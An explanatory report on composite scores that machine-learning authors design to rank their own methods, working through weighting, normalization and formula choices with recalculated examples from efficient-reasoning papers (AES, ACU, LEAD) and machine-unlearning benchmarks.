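# Composite scores designed by the authors of the methods they rank

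## What is a composite score, and why do authors of new methods make their own?

A composite score is one number computed from two or more measurements of a method. Each measurement is a component of the score. Machine-learning researchers use composite scores to rank methods that differ in several ways, usually in accuracy and the amount of computing they need. An author-made score is a composite score that researchers define in the same paper as a method it ranks.

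Researchers want these scores because the methods they compare involve trade-offs. Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. The working helps with hard problems, but every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time, so researchers have published many methods for shortening it. Shortening often reduces accuracy. *CoT-Valve* (2025), which introduced one such method, compared it with several baselines (existing methods used for comparison) on grade-school maths problems. One baseline, O1-Pruner, got 96.5% of the problems right with answers averaging 534 tokens. CoT-Valve, applied to the same model, got 95.4% right with an average of 288.5 tokens.

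O1-Pruner is more accurate but CoT-Valve uses fewer tokens, so it isn't clear which method is better overall. The CoT-Valve paper therefore defined a new metric, Accuracy per Computation Unit (ACU), which divides accuracy by the product of the model's parameter count and the number of tokens. CoT-Valve scores higher on ACU, with 1.03 to O1-Pruner's 0.56.

### Building a score in four steps

People who rank countries have been building composite scores for much longer, and the OECD publishes a manual for it, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It lists ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to designing the charts. The arithmetic takes four steps: choosing the components, normalizing them, weighting them and combining them. An example with two invented methods can show all four.

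For example, a paper might measure gains and losses against an unmodified reference model that answers 80% of questions correctly and costs $10 per thousand questions. Method A raises accuracy to 84% but also raises the cost to $12. Method B cuts the cost to $5 but lowers accuracy to 76%.

A score whose only components are accuracy and token count leaves out waiting time, memory and the reasons for wrong answers. Those reasons can matter a lot. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model with faulty logic, a model that runs out of tokens before finishing and a model that is merely wordy can all have the same accuracy per token.

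The second step is normalization, which rescales the components so that they can be combined. A percentage of correct answers cannot be meaningfully added to an amount in dollars. One option is to express each component as a percentage change from the reference model. Method A is then 5% more accurate and 20% more expensive, while B is 5% less accurate and 50% cheaper. Another option is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest value in the comparison 0 and the highest 1. Method A would then get 1 for accuracy and 0 for cheapness, and B the reverse. Some scores require normalization even within a single component. The cost component of *ReEfBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, combines raw token counts with the frequency of planning and reflection steps, so *ReEfBench* scales both to between 0 and 1 before averaging them.

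The next step is to choose the weights, the numbers that set how much each component counts. If the components are again percentage changes, and accuracy has a weight of 5 and cost a weight of 1, then a 1% gain in accuracy is worth as much as a 5% saving in cost. The weights act as an exchange rate between components, and someone has to set it. The OECD manual describes many statistical and survey techniques for choosing weights, but concludes that weights are "essentially value judgements" whichever technique produces them.

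The last step is to combine. The simplest way is to add:

score = (weight × % change in accuracy) + % saving in cost

With an accuracy weight of 5, Method A scores 5 × 5 − 20 = 5 and Method B scores 5 × (−5) + 50 = 25, so B wins. Raising the weight to 10, without retraining or retesting either method, gives A a score of 30 and B a score of 0, so A wins. The two methods tie at a weight of 7.

Besides adding measurements, authors multiply them, divide them or take various kinds of average. Even a formula without explicit weights sets a trade-off between the measurements. *ExpThink* (2026), another paper with a method for shortening reasoning, divides accuracy by thousands of tokens and calls the result Intelligence per Token. Under that formula, halving the tokens raises the score as much as doubling the accuracy. Another approach avoids units by using a method's win rate, which is the share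 of pairwise comparisons with other methods that it wins, averaged over tasks, but this counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

A method is on the Pareto front if no other method is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Methods A and B and the reference model are all on the front. A method with 75% accuracy at $6 would not be, because B is cheaper and more accurate, and no sensible weights would rank it above B. Weights only matter for choosing among methods on the front.

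Recomputing the ranking with weights of 3, 5 and 10 would show that it changes. Checking whether a ranking holds under other reasonable choices is called sensitivity analysis. Finally, min-max scaling depends on which methods are compared, because their results set the 0 and the 1. Adding or removing one method can therefore change the order of two others, which is called rank reversal.

### The case for making a new score

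It would be easy to read all this as an argument for banning author-made scores. The authors have good reasons, though.

One reason to create a new score is that a new problem may have no accepted metric. Before reasoning models, hardly anyone needed to measure whether a language model was thinking too long. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Ma and Wang, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 used 619 tokens to add 1 and 2, when 17 would have been enough. Accuracy does not measure this problem, since the answer was correct.

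Length alone is no better as a measure. In *From Long to Short*, Han, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model on a set of competition maths problems. When the model was prompted directly, its responses averaged 13 tokens, by far the shortest result on that set. A ranking by length would put that result first, although the model got only 5.6% of the problems right. Han and colleagues wanted a measure that penalises wrong answers and found no suitable one, so they adapted ACU.

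Readers and reviewers also want one number that they can compare across methods, and they have come to expect it. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined results from 3,867 papers, covering 2,298 benchmark datasets, and found only a single type of metric for 77.2% of the datasets. A paper that reports two conflicting numbers departs from this practice. Han and colleagues write that accuracy and length can conflict, "obscuring a clear comparison between methods".

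The best reason to use a formula rather than an opinion is that other people can check it. If the researchers who proposed method B had written only that it "strikes a better balance" between accuracy and the parameters and tokens it uses, they would still have weighed these against each other, but reviewers couldn't have seen how. With ACU, any reader can take the accuracy, parameter count and token count from the table, recompute the score, and then try a different formula on the same figures. The OECD manual similarly says of country rankings that the lack of an objective way to set weights does not by itself invalidate a composite, as long as the whole process is transparent.

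The F-measure, a standard score for classifiers, is a respectable precedent for composite scores. It combines precision (how many of the flagged cases are real) with recall (how many of the real cases get flagged), and a parameter called beta adjusts their relative weight. A beta other than 1 appeared only once in the data that Blagec and colleagues collected, so in practice the field uses equal weights. Researchers who use the F-measure today are therefore using a composite score they didn't design. Plain accuracy is a single metric, so it has no components to weight.

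What has happened in efficient reasoning looks rather different from that settled convention. In their 2025 survey of this one small area, Feng and colleagues describe eight recently proposed measures of reasoning efficiency, from seven papers, all dated 2024 or 2025. The list includes ACU, an outcome efficiency, a process efficiency, an overthinking score and an underthinking score. It also includes the Accuracy-Efficiency Score, which arrived with O1-Pruner, so the two rivals from the start of this section each came with their own yardstick. Not all eight are composites of accuracy and cost, but the survey ends its list by asking for better combined metrics. (Ma and Wang, it should be said, are also among the authors of CoT-Valve.)

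Han and colleagues later added Accuracy per Effective Length. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) added Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy, which applies min-max scaling to length and then reduces a method's accuracy according to a tunable penalty. ExpThink added Intelligence per Token in 2026.

Many authors don't use a composite score. Feng and colleagues note that most studies still report performance and efficiency separately. For example, *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy and mean response length as two measures.

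### The conflict of interest

Researchers who design a composite score to rank their own method against others also choose how much accuracy counts relative to cost. In the invented example, method B ranks first if the accuracy weight is below 7, and method A ranks first if it is above 7. B's developers could reasonably defend a low weight, because a company answering millions of easy customer questions would give up some accuracy to halve its bill. A's developers could reasonably defend a high weight by pointing to medical questions.

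The effect can be strong. On ACU, O1-Pruner would have scored about 0.59 at its 534 tokens even if it had answered every problem correctly, while CoT-Valve scored 1.03. With that formula, no improvement in accuracy alone could have closed the gap, which matters to readers who care mainly about accuracy.

Han and colleagues' results are a milder case. Their method, EDIT, had the highest accuracy outright in 7 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and tied for it in another 4. It gave the shortest answers in 17. On their own composite, it came first in 20, so it looks more dominant on the composite than on accuracy or length alone. But EDIT never trailed the most accurate baseline by more than 2.3 percentage points, so it would probably have done well on many other reasonable scores too. Han and colleagues also plotted accuracy under fixed token budgets, and EDIT led there as well.

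This conflict starts with the choice of components, before any weights are assigned. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) surveys 80 methods for speeding up a stage of training in which a model generates practice answers. A method can make this stage more efficient by running the system faster or by learning more from the same amount of work. The survey found that 67 of the 80 methods came with figures for only one of the two. Of 17 methods that filter the practice questions, 12 reduced the amount of work, but their papers did not measure how much time that saved. In the survey's words, papers "evaluate the effect their method was designed for". Most of these evaluations are not composite scores, but researchers choose the components of a composite score in the same way.

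Researchers can design a score that favors their own method without acting in bad faith. People who spend a year making answers shorter tend to think short answers matter. That belief led them to build the method, and it will also shape the score they consider fair.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for defensible choices that are left open to researchers and can change a result. These include whether to combine or transform specific measures, as a composite score does. In one of their simulations, there was no real effect and a researcher had two correlated outcome measures. Testing each measure and then their average, and counting any significant result as a success, raised the rate of false findings from the nominal 5% to 9.5%. Simmons and colleagues attributed this behavior to ambiguity about the right choice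 together with the desire for a result, and explicitly not to malice.

The analogy is imperfect because a ranking of methods is not a significance test, so their percentages do not carry over. But both conditions are present here, since there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against tokens, and authors would like their method to win. How much their methods gain from this is a separate question that requires measurement.

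An author who picks the weight after seeing the results knows whether to set it above or below 7. Preregistration, making a dated record of a study's design and planned analysis before its results are known, would remove that knowledge but not the preference for short answers.

Benchmark organisers, by contrast, usually have no method of their own in the table. In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared seven existing methods across six models and four datasets. They criticised both ACU and the Accuracy-Efficiency Score, and proposed a new score, the E³-Score. This is close to a neutral comparison, meaning one run by people with no stake in any of the methods, although organisers do benefit if their benchmark and score are widely adopted.

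Designers also have expectations about which models should rank highest. *OckBench* (2025) ranks models by accuracy minus a penalty for length, with two constants that control the penalty. Its designers support their choice of constants by noting that the resulting ranking puts stronger frontier models above weaker ones, such as GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4. This is a reasonable check, but it also means that GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 on this score is partly something the designers were looking for when they set the constants.

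## How do the weights decide which method wins?

The weights set how much money each additional correct answer is worth in the score. In the invented example of methods A and B, the reference model gives 800 correct answers per thousand and costs $10, so a 1% increase in correct answers is 8 answers and a 1% saving is 10 cents. With an accuracy weight of 5, those 8 answers count for as much as a saving of 50 cents, or about 6 cents each. With a weight of 10, they count for 12.5 cents each.

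Method A gets 840 questions right for $12, and method B gets 760 right for $5. A therefore gets 80 more correct answers for $7 more, or 8.75 cents per additional correct answer. A company should choose A if each wrong answer costs it more than 8.75 cents, and B if it costs less. In the score, 8.75 cents per answer corresponds to a weight of 7, where the two methods tie.

The same calculation works for any two methods under a score that adds its components. Setting the two scores equal and solving for the weight gives:

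swap weight = (B's saving − A's saving) ÷ (A's accuracy change − B's accuracy change)

For A and B, the swap weight is (50 − (−20)) ÷ (5 − (−5)) = 70 ÷ 10 = 7. The more accurate method wins above the swap weight, and the cheaper one wins below it. If one method is both cheaper and more accurate, the swap weight is negative, so no positive weight can change the order.

When two methods have nearly the same accuracy, the denominator is very small, so a tiny error in measuring accuracy changes the swap weight a lot.

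### The Accuracy-Efficiency Score

One author-made score has spread well beyond the paper that introduced it. In January 2025, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, proposed the Accuracy-Efficiency Score (AES) along with a method for shortening the answers of reasoning models. AES uses two relative changes, both measured against the model before shortening: the fraction of tokens saved, and the fraction of accuracy gained or lost. The formula has two branches:

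- If accuracy holds or rises: AES = α × length saving + β × accuracy gain
- If accuracy falls: AES = α × length saving − γ × accuracy loss

The default values are α = 1, β = 3 and γ = 5. Shortening answers by 20% with no change in accuracy gives a score of 0.20. If accuracy also rises by 2%, the score is 0.26, and if it falls by 2%, the score is 0.10. The unmodified model always scores 0.

Luo and colleagues explain these numbers in one sentence, saying that they set γ above β to emphasise the penalty for losing accuracy. That explains why γ (5) is larger than β (3), but not why it is 5 rather than 4 or 10, which would fit the reason equally well.

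The rate at which the default weights trade accuracy against tokens also depends on the benchmark. Marco-o1-7B, one of the models in the paper, averages 530 tokens and 89.2% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With a penalty of 5, one lost correct answer there cancels out a saving of about 3,000 tokens. On maths questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, the same model averages 1,112 tokens and 57.1% accuracy, and with the same penalty one lost correct answer cancels out a saving of about 9,700 tokens. It may well be reasonable to give more weight to a correct answer on a harder question, but researchers who copy the 5 to a new benchmark are setting a new rate, whether they mean to or not.

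The weights hardly mattered in the paper that introduced them. Luo and colleagues compared O1-Pruner with three baselines: a prompt asking for a fast solution, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the two shortest correct solutions to each problem, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trained the model to prefer its short correct solutions to its longest one. These are the averages over three sets of maths problems for Marco-o1-7B, with a recalculation of AES in the last column:

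| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | AES as printed | AES by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 73.4 | 932 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-solving prompt | 69.9 | 874 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| SFT | 73.3 | 880 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DPO | 72.3 | 650 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| O1-Pruner | 76.8 | 554 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

O1-Pruner gave the most accurate and shortest answers on all three problem sets. On a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, its answers were the shortest on all three sets and the most accurate on two. On the third, DPO was more accurate (91.7% versus 91.0%) but used more tokens (1,999 versus 1,385). The weight on accuracy gains would have to rise from 3 to about 36 for DPO to win there. A reader could pick the same winners from the accuracy and length columns without using AES.

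The last two columns of the table differ because of an apparent mistake. On GSM8K, the fast-solving prompt cut tokens by 15.7% and lost 8.4% of the accuracy, so the stated formula gives 0.157 − 5 × 0.084, or −0.26. The printed score is 0.41, which matches the formula for an accuracy gain, 0.157 + 3 × 0.084. In all ten cases where a baseline lost accuracy on a problem set, the printed score matches the gain formula.

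This error favours O1-Pruner's rivals, so self-interest can't explain it. O1-Pruner never lost accuracy, so its own scores are correct, and it ranks first either way. On GSM8K, the printed table gives the prompt 0.41, close to O1-Pruner's 0.43, but by the stated formula the prompt is much worse than leaving the model alone. A composite score can hide an error that would be obvious in a raw column, because few readers will recompute the score. AES figures for these baselines are worth checking against the conference version (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), which came out in July 2026.

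### A score that resembles the training reward

Luo and colleagues trained O1-Pruner with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a formula rewards the good ones. Their reward for an answer is:

reward = (reference length ÷ answer length − 1) + λ × (correctness − reference accuracy)

Correctness is 1 or 0. The reference length and accuracy are averages over several attempts by the unmodified model at the same problem. The main experiments use λ = 2.

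AES has much the same structure as O1-Pruner's reward. Both add a length term, measured relative to the unmodified model, to a weighted change in accuracy. Halving the length adds 1 to the reward but 0.5 to AES, the reward uses absolute differences in accuracy where AES uses relative ones, and only AES penalises a loss in accuracy more than it rewards an equal gain. Still, O1-Pruner was trained to maximise something close to the score that later ranked it. The prompt, SFT and DPO were also meant to produce short correct answers, but they had no explicit term for accuracy relative to the reference.

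Because of this resemblance, a high AES confirms that the training achieved its aim, but it is weaker evidence that a user with other priorities would choose the same method. The resemblance is not a sign of bad faith.

Luo and colleagues also used the score to check their method's settings. They tried λ at 0, 1, 2 and 5 on Marco-o1-7B and got average AES values of 0.49, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45. λ = 2 scored highest, but λ = 1 was only 0.01 lower, with slightly shorter answers and slightly lower accuracy.

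### How the penalty went from 5 to 10

ShorterBetter, APR and Step Pruner, three later methods for shortening reasoning, kept the weights of 1, 3 and 5. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the 1 and the 3 but doubled the penalty for lost accuracy from 5 to 10.

Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO) is meant to fix a weighting problem in training itself. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty reduces their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The three wrong answers get 0. The group average is about 0.26, so the longest correct answer is now below average, and the algorithm discourages it as though it were wrong. DRPO compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another, so a long correct answer gets less encouragement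 but is never discouraged.

Li and colleagues explain the 10 only briefly, saying it is meant "to emphasize the importance of minimizing performance degradation". Luo and colleagues gave nearly the same reason for the 5. Li and colleagues' reason also matches the purpose of DRPO, which is to shorten reasoning while losing as little accuracy as possible.

The change probably didn't help DRPO win. The paper's AES table compares DRPO with three other methods on models of three sizes, and DRPO has the highest accuracy and the shortest answers at every size. With a common reference model, it would therefore have come first under any positive weights.

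The higher penalty does make the rival methods look worse. One of them, RLOO-LP, shortened a 7B model's answers by 38% while losing 7.1% of its accuracy. (A 7B model has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.) That result scores −0.33 with a penalty of 10 and would score about +0.03 with a penalty of 5. Li and colleagues treat the other methods' negative scores as a sign of inefficiency, but in this case the score is negative because of the choice of weight.

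They also changed each method's reference from the original model to a version trained in the same way but without a reward for short answers. For DRPO on the 7B model, that version averaged 3,053 tokens, while the original model averaged 4,119. DRPO's 1,502 tokens are a 51% saving against the first and a 64% saving against the second. The meaning of a penalty of 10 therefore depends on the reference.

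### LEAD and its rivals

*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the weight of 10 from Li and colleagues but went back to measuring against the original model. Its method sets a target length for each problem, equal to the average length of the model's correct answers to it. The method also adjusts the balance between correctness and brevity during training. The two rewards start with equal weights, but the weight on brevity falls to roughly 0.08 within about 50 steps and stays near that level. LEAD tends to produce more accurate and longer answers than its rivals, so a heavy penalty for lost accuracy helps its score.

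Wei and colleagues tested LEAD against other trained methods in four settings. Two use a 1.5B model, with answers during training capped at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The others use a 7B model and Qwen3-4B, where the only trained rival is GRPO with a length reward. LEAD had the highest accuracy of the trained methods in all four. It also had the highest AES in all four, but a recalculation from the printed accuracies and lengths shows how much of that depends on the penalty:

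| Setting | Rival | LEAD and rival, penalty 10 (printed) | LEAD and rival, penalty 5 (recalculated) | Swap point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 cap | DRPO | 0.68 and 0.50 | 0.68 and 0.61 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, 8,000 cap | GDPO | 0.54 and 0.53 | 0.54 and 0.59 | 9.6 |
| 7B, 4,000 cap | DRPO | −0.11 and −0.14 | 0.11 and 0.17 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4,000 cap | GRPO | −0.32 and −0.49 | −0.01 and 0.02 | 5.5 |

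GDPO is a variant of GRPO that rescales the rewards for correctness and length separately before adding them. With the original penalty of 5, LEAD keeps first place in only one of the four settings.

The 7B row is worth working through. The original model has an average accuracy of 68.20% and an average length of 6,631 tokens. LEAD gets 65.17% with 4,417 tokens, so it saves 33.4% of the tokens and loses 4.44% of the accuracy. DRPO gets 63.99% with 3,466 tokens, a saving of 47.7% and a loss of 6.17%. The swap point is the difference in savings divided by the difference in losses:

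(47.7 − 33.4) ÷ (6.17 − 4.44) ≈ 8.3

Changing one weight changes which method ranks first on the same results. LEAD ranks first when the weight is above 8.3, DRPO when it is between about 3.2 and 8.3, and GDPO when it is below about 3.2. GDPO saves 67% of the tokens but loses 12% of the accuracy.

The comparison is easier to judge in tokens. Over a thousand problems, LEAD gets about 12 more right than DRPO and uses about 951,000 more tokens, or about 81,000 for each additional correct answer. On these benchmarks, a correct answer is worth about 49,000 tokens under a penalty of 5 and about 97,000 under a penalty of 10. The right penalty depends on what the answers are for.

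Wei and colleagues rank only the trained methods, but leaving the model alone is also an option. At a penalty of 10, both 7B scores are negative, so the untouched model ranks first with a score of 0. Once it is included, LEAD doesn't come first on the 7B model at any penalty. DRPO saves 7.7% of the tokens for each 1% of accuracy it loses, and LEAD saves 7.5%. DRPO therefore beats LEAD at any penalty below 7.7, and the untouched model beats both at any penalty above that. The same thing happens with Qwen3-4B, where GRPO takes the place of DRPO.

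LEAD is still the right choice on the 7B model for someone who can allow 4,500 tokens per answer and wants the most accurate of these methods within that limit. A score that trades accuracy against length at a fixed rate can't represent that preference.

### How solid are these swaps?

The accuracies are statistically uncertain, so the swap points are too. Wei and colleagues resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much the accuracy difference between LEAD and DRPO might vary. For the 7B models, they report a difference of 1.17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to +3.09.

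With the printed lengths, LEAD has to be about 0.98 points more accurate than DRPO to win with a penalty of 10, and about 1.96 points with a penalty of 5. Both thresholds are well inside the interval, and so is zero. If the true difference were at the top of the interval, LEAD would overtake DRPO at a penalty of about 3.2. If it were zero or less, no penalty would put LEAD ahead. The 7B results therefore don't show which method has the higher AES with either penalty.

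The accuracy differences behind the other reversals are more certain. With the 8,000-token cap, LEAD is 3.17 points more accurate than GDPO (interval 1.31 to 5.33), and on Qwen3-4B it is 3.06 points more accurate than GRPO (1.04 to 5.13), so it is almost certainly the more accurate method in both cases. But LEAD also uses more tokens, 5,620 against GDPO's 3,252 in the first case, and testing on more questions would not show whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra tokens.

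LEAD's win in the remaining setting, the 1.5B model with the 4,000-token cap, is robust. LEAD was more accurate than the original model there, so the penalty for lost accuracy doesn't affect its score. The penalty would have to fall to about 1.6 before the first rival, GRPO, matched its score. Wei and colleagues also repeated the training three times with the data in different orders. With the penalty of 10, LEAD averaged 0.67 and DRPO 0.50. A penalty of 5 would raise DRPO's average only to 0.60.

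Wei and colleagues took the weight of 10 from the paper of their strongest rival, and they name the source. Copying a competitor's weight is a sensible way to avoid suspicion of having tuned it. They also publish the accuracies, lengths and intervals needed for the recalculation, and they report that two released 7B models trained with another method, LASER, were more accurate than LEAD's and gave shorter responses, although their training used more data and a higher length cap.

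By 2026 the literature contained at least two values for the penalty, 5 and 10, each with a respectable citation. Researchers who borrow a weight still have to choose which paper to take it from. Reporting the score under both values would have required one more column.

### NetScore and the use of exponents as weights

The practice is older than reasoning models. Wong (2018), in *NetScore*, proposed a score for image-recognition networks that have to run on phones and other small devices. It multiplies and divides its components, and the exponents do the work of weights:

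NetScore = 20 × log [ accuracy² ÷ (parameters^0.5 × operations^0.5) ]

Accuracy is the percentage of images for which the network's first guess is correct. Operations are the multiplications and additions needed to process an image, counted in billions, and parameters are counted in millions. Taking the logarithm turns the exponents into weights of 2 for accuracy and −0.5 each for operations and parameters. The ratio between the weights sets the trade-off, so a small relative gain in accuracy, such as 1%, makes up for about 4% more parameters.

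Wong explains that accuracy gets the largest exponent, 2, because a network with unreasonably low accuracy is useless in practice, however small or fast. That is a good argument for a minimum accuracy, but NetScore doesn't set one. A network with 40% accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% if it has a quarter of the parameters and needs a quarter of the operations, even if 40% is too low to be useful.

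In the 2018 paper, Wong ranked 60 existing networks, with SqueezeNext, CondenseNet and MobileNetv2 at the top. He was not promoting a network of his own, so NetScore did not begin as the kind of author-made score this report covers. He described it as "by no means perfect" and hoped it would start a conversation about better measures.

A year later his group used the score to choose a design of its own. Wang and Wong (2019), in *Enabling Computer Vision Driven Assistive Devices for the Visually Impaired*, wanted an object detector for OLIV, a system that helps people with impaired vision find misplaced items indoors. The detector had to run on a cheap local device because sending pictures of someone's home to a cloud service raises privacy concerns. They trained versions of an existing network with different widths and image resolutions, and picked the one with the highest modified NetScore.

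The 2019 modifications replaced the count of operations with the running time measured on an ordinary processor, and changed the exponents for accuracy, parameters and computing effort from 2, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, 0.45 and 0.2. Only the ratios between the exponents affect a ranking, because doubling every exponent doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. In 2018, a 1% gain in accuracy offset about 4% more parameters or about 4% more operations. In 2019, it offset about 2.2% more parameters or about 5% more running time.

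Wang and Wong give the same reason for the later exponents, that accuracy matters most, this time because it determines how useful the device is to its owner. Yet accuracy counts for barely half as much relative to size as it did under the earlier exponents. They do not explain why 0.45 and 0.2 suit the device better than other values below 1.

They do have a better justification than most for setting their own weights, because they were choosing among versions of one network for one device whose requirements they knew, and the ranking included no competing methods that the weights could disadvantage.

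## Does it matter whether the parts are added, multiplied or averaged in another way?

AES adds its components and NetScore multiplies them. This choice can change a ranking even when the weights are equal, because the formula determines how much a strength in one component can make up for a weakness in another.

Machine unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, is a good example. A company might want a model to forget the photos of a user who has asked for their deletion, or how to make a weapon. The thorough solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. That takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed many methods that use less by editing the existing model. Crude edits damage the rest of the model, so researchers measure both how well the model has forgotten the target and how much of its other ability, or utility, it has kept.

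Two hypothetical unlearning methods are scored from 0 to 1 on forgetting and on retained utility. Method A gets 1.0 for forgetting and 0.4 for retained utility. Method B gets 0.62 for both.

| Formula | Calculation for components x and y | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x + y) ÷ 2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | √(x × y) | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Product | x × y | 0.40 | 0.38 |
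| Harmonic mean | 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y) | 0.57 | 0.62 |

A scores higher than B under the arithmetic mean and the product, but lower under the harmonic mean. The geometric mean always gives the same order as the product because it is the product's square root.

Each formula sets a different trade-off between utility and forgetting. Under the arithmetic mean, 0.01 more utility makes up for 0.01 less forgetting, however good or bad the method already is. Under the product, a small percentage gain in utility makes up for about the same percentage loss in forgetting. Because Method A has so little utility, another 0.01 of it makes up for about 0.024 less forgetting under the product and about 0.06 less under the harmonic mean.

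The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are the same when a method's component scores are equal, and differ most when the scores are far apart. For example, a method that erases the target knowledge by wrecking the whole model might score 1.0 for forgetting and 0.1 for utility. Its arithmetic mean is 0.55, its geometric mean 0.32 and its harmonic mean 0.18. The harmonic mean makes sense if a model with low utility is no use to anyone, but someone who has to remove dangerous knowledge might reasonably prefer this method despite its low harmonic mean.

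### The gap to a retrained model

Since retraining is the gold standard, many papers score an unlearning method by how closely its results match those of a retrained model. The "average gap" comes from *SalUn* (2023), which also introduced the SalUn unlearning method. It is the arithmetic mean of the differences from the retrained model on four measurements: errors on the data to be forgotten, accuracy on the remaining training data, accuracy on test data, and the result of a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to detect whether a given example was in the training data.

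In one of the paper's comparisons, SalUn differed from the retrained model by 2.09, 1.25, 1.44 and 0.40 percentage points, for an average gap of 1.29. A variant called SalUn-soft had a smaller average gap, 0.94, although its gap on the attack was larger, at 1.95 points. The paper's authors designed both methods and the score.

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) proposed a "tug-of-war" score (ToW) based on the same kind of gap. It subtracts the accuracy gap from 1 for the forgotten data, the retained data and the test data, then multiplies the three results.

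For good methods, the two formulas nearly always agree, because the product of several numbers close to 1 is roughly 1 minus the sum of the gaps. Multiplying all four of SalUn's terms gives 0.949, and subtracting the sum of its gaps from 1 gives 0.948. The formulas can rank methods differently when one gap is large. Suppose one method is 40 points off on the forgotten data and exactly right on the other two, while another is 14 points off on all three. The first has the better average gap (13.3 points against 14), but the second has the better ToW (0.64 against 0.60).

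You can't always tell a score's formula from its name. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, report an "Average GAP" that is a product of four terms, like ToW. Both formulas are still in use. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares its own method, AMUN, with others by the average gap, and *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses ToW.

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which ran on the website Kaggle in late 2023 and drew 1,121 teams, also used a product. The teams received a model that guessed people's ages from photos and had to make it forget some of those people. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the organisers' formula:

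final score = forgetting quality × (retain accuracy ÷ retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ retrained model's test accuracy)

To measure forgetting quality, the organisers compared the outputs of many unlearned and retrained models on each photo. The harder it was to tell the two groups apart, the more points they gave the photo. The formula has no explicit weights, but it multiplies forgetting quality by two measures of utility, so a method that loses 10% of its accuracy on both sets of data keeps only 81% of its points.

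Multiplying the parts did change how the leading entries compared. The entry Sebastian had the best forgetting quality, but it removed 99% of the model's weights (its internal parameters) and lost more points for utility than any other entry.

The organisers designed the score and the competing teams supplied the methods, so the competition itself was close to a neutral comparison. In their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues added five existing algorithms, including SCRUB and NegGrad+, which come from an earlier paper by four of the same researchers. Several competition entries beat the existing algorithms. Triantafillou and colleagues caution that the teams had worked to improve their entries on this score during the competition, while the existing algorithms may have had other aims.

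### The harmonic mean in OpenUnlearning

In the competition, multiplying the parts reduced the lead of the method that forgot best. A harmonic mean can move a method from near the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *OpenUnlearning*, a suite of tools for testing unlearning, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about some of 200 invented authors. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score measures how closely a model's results under membership inference attacks match those of a retrained model.

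Each of the three components is itself a harmonic mean of more detailed measurements. Dorna and colleagues chose this formula because a high score then requires strong performance in every part. The last two columns of this table are recalculations from their rounded figures:

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean (printed) | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
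| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

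SimNPO comes first under all three formulas. GradDiff comes last under the harmonic and geometric means but second under the arithmetic mean. It makes the model forget so aggressively that the model no longer behaves like one that never saw the data, so its privacy score is almost zero. Whether that score should put the method last depends on why someone wants the data removed. For a deletion request it probably should, because an attacker could still work out whose data the model once contained.

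Dorna and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out privacy. GradDiff comes first in it, with 0.87, and a recalculation puts SimNPO sixth, with 0.48. They warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings.

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only forgetting and utility, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which people who use unlearning in practice don't have. But the score on which GradDiff came last also included privacy.

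The formula didn't help AltPO, which the two lead authors had also developed. AltPO scored only 0.15, and an arithmetic mean would have moved it up to third place.

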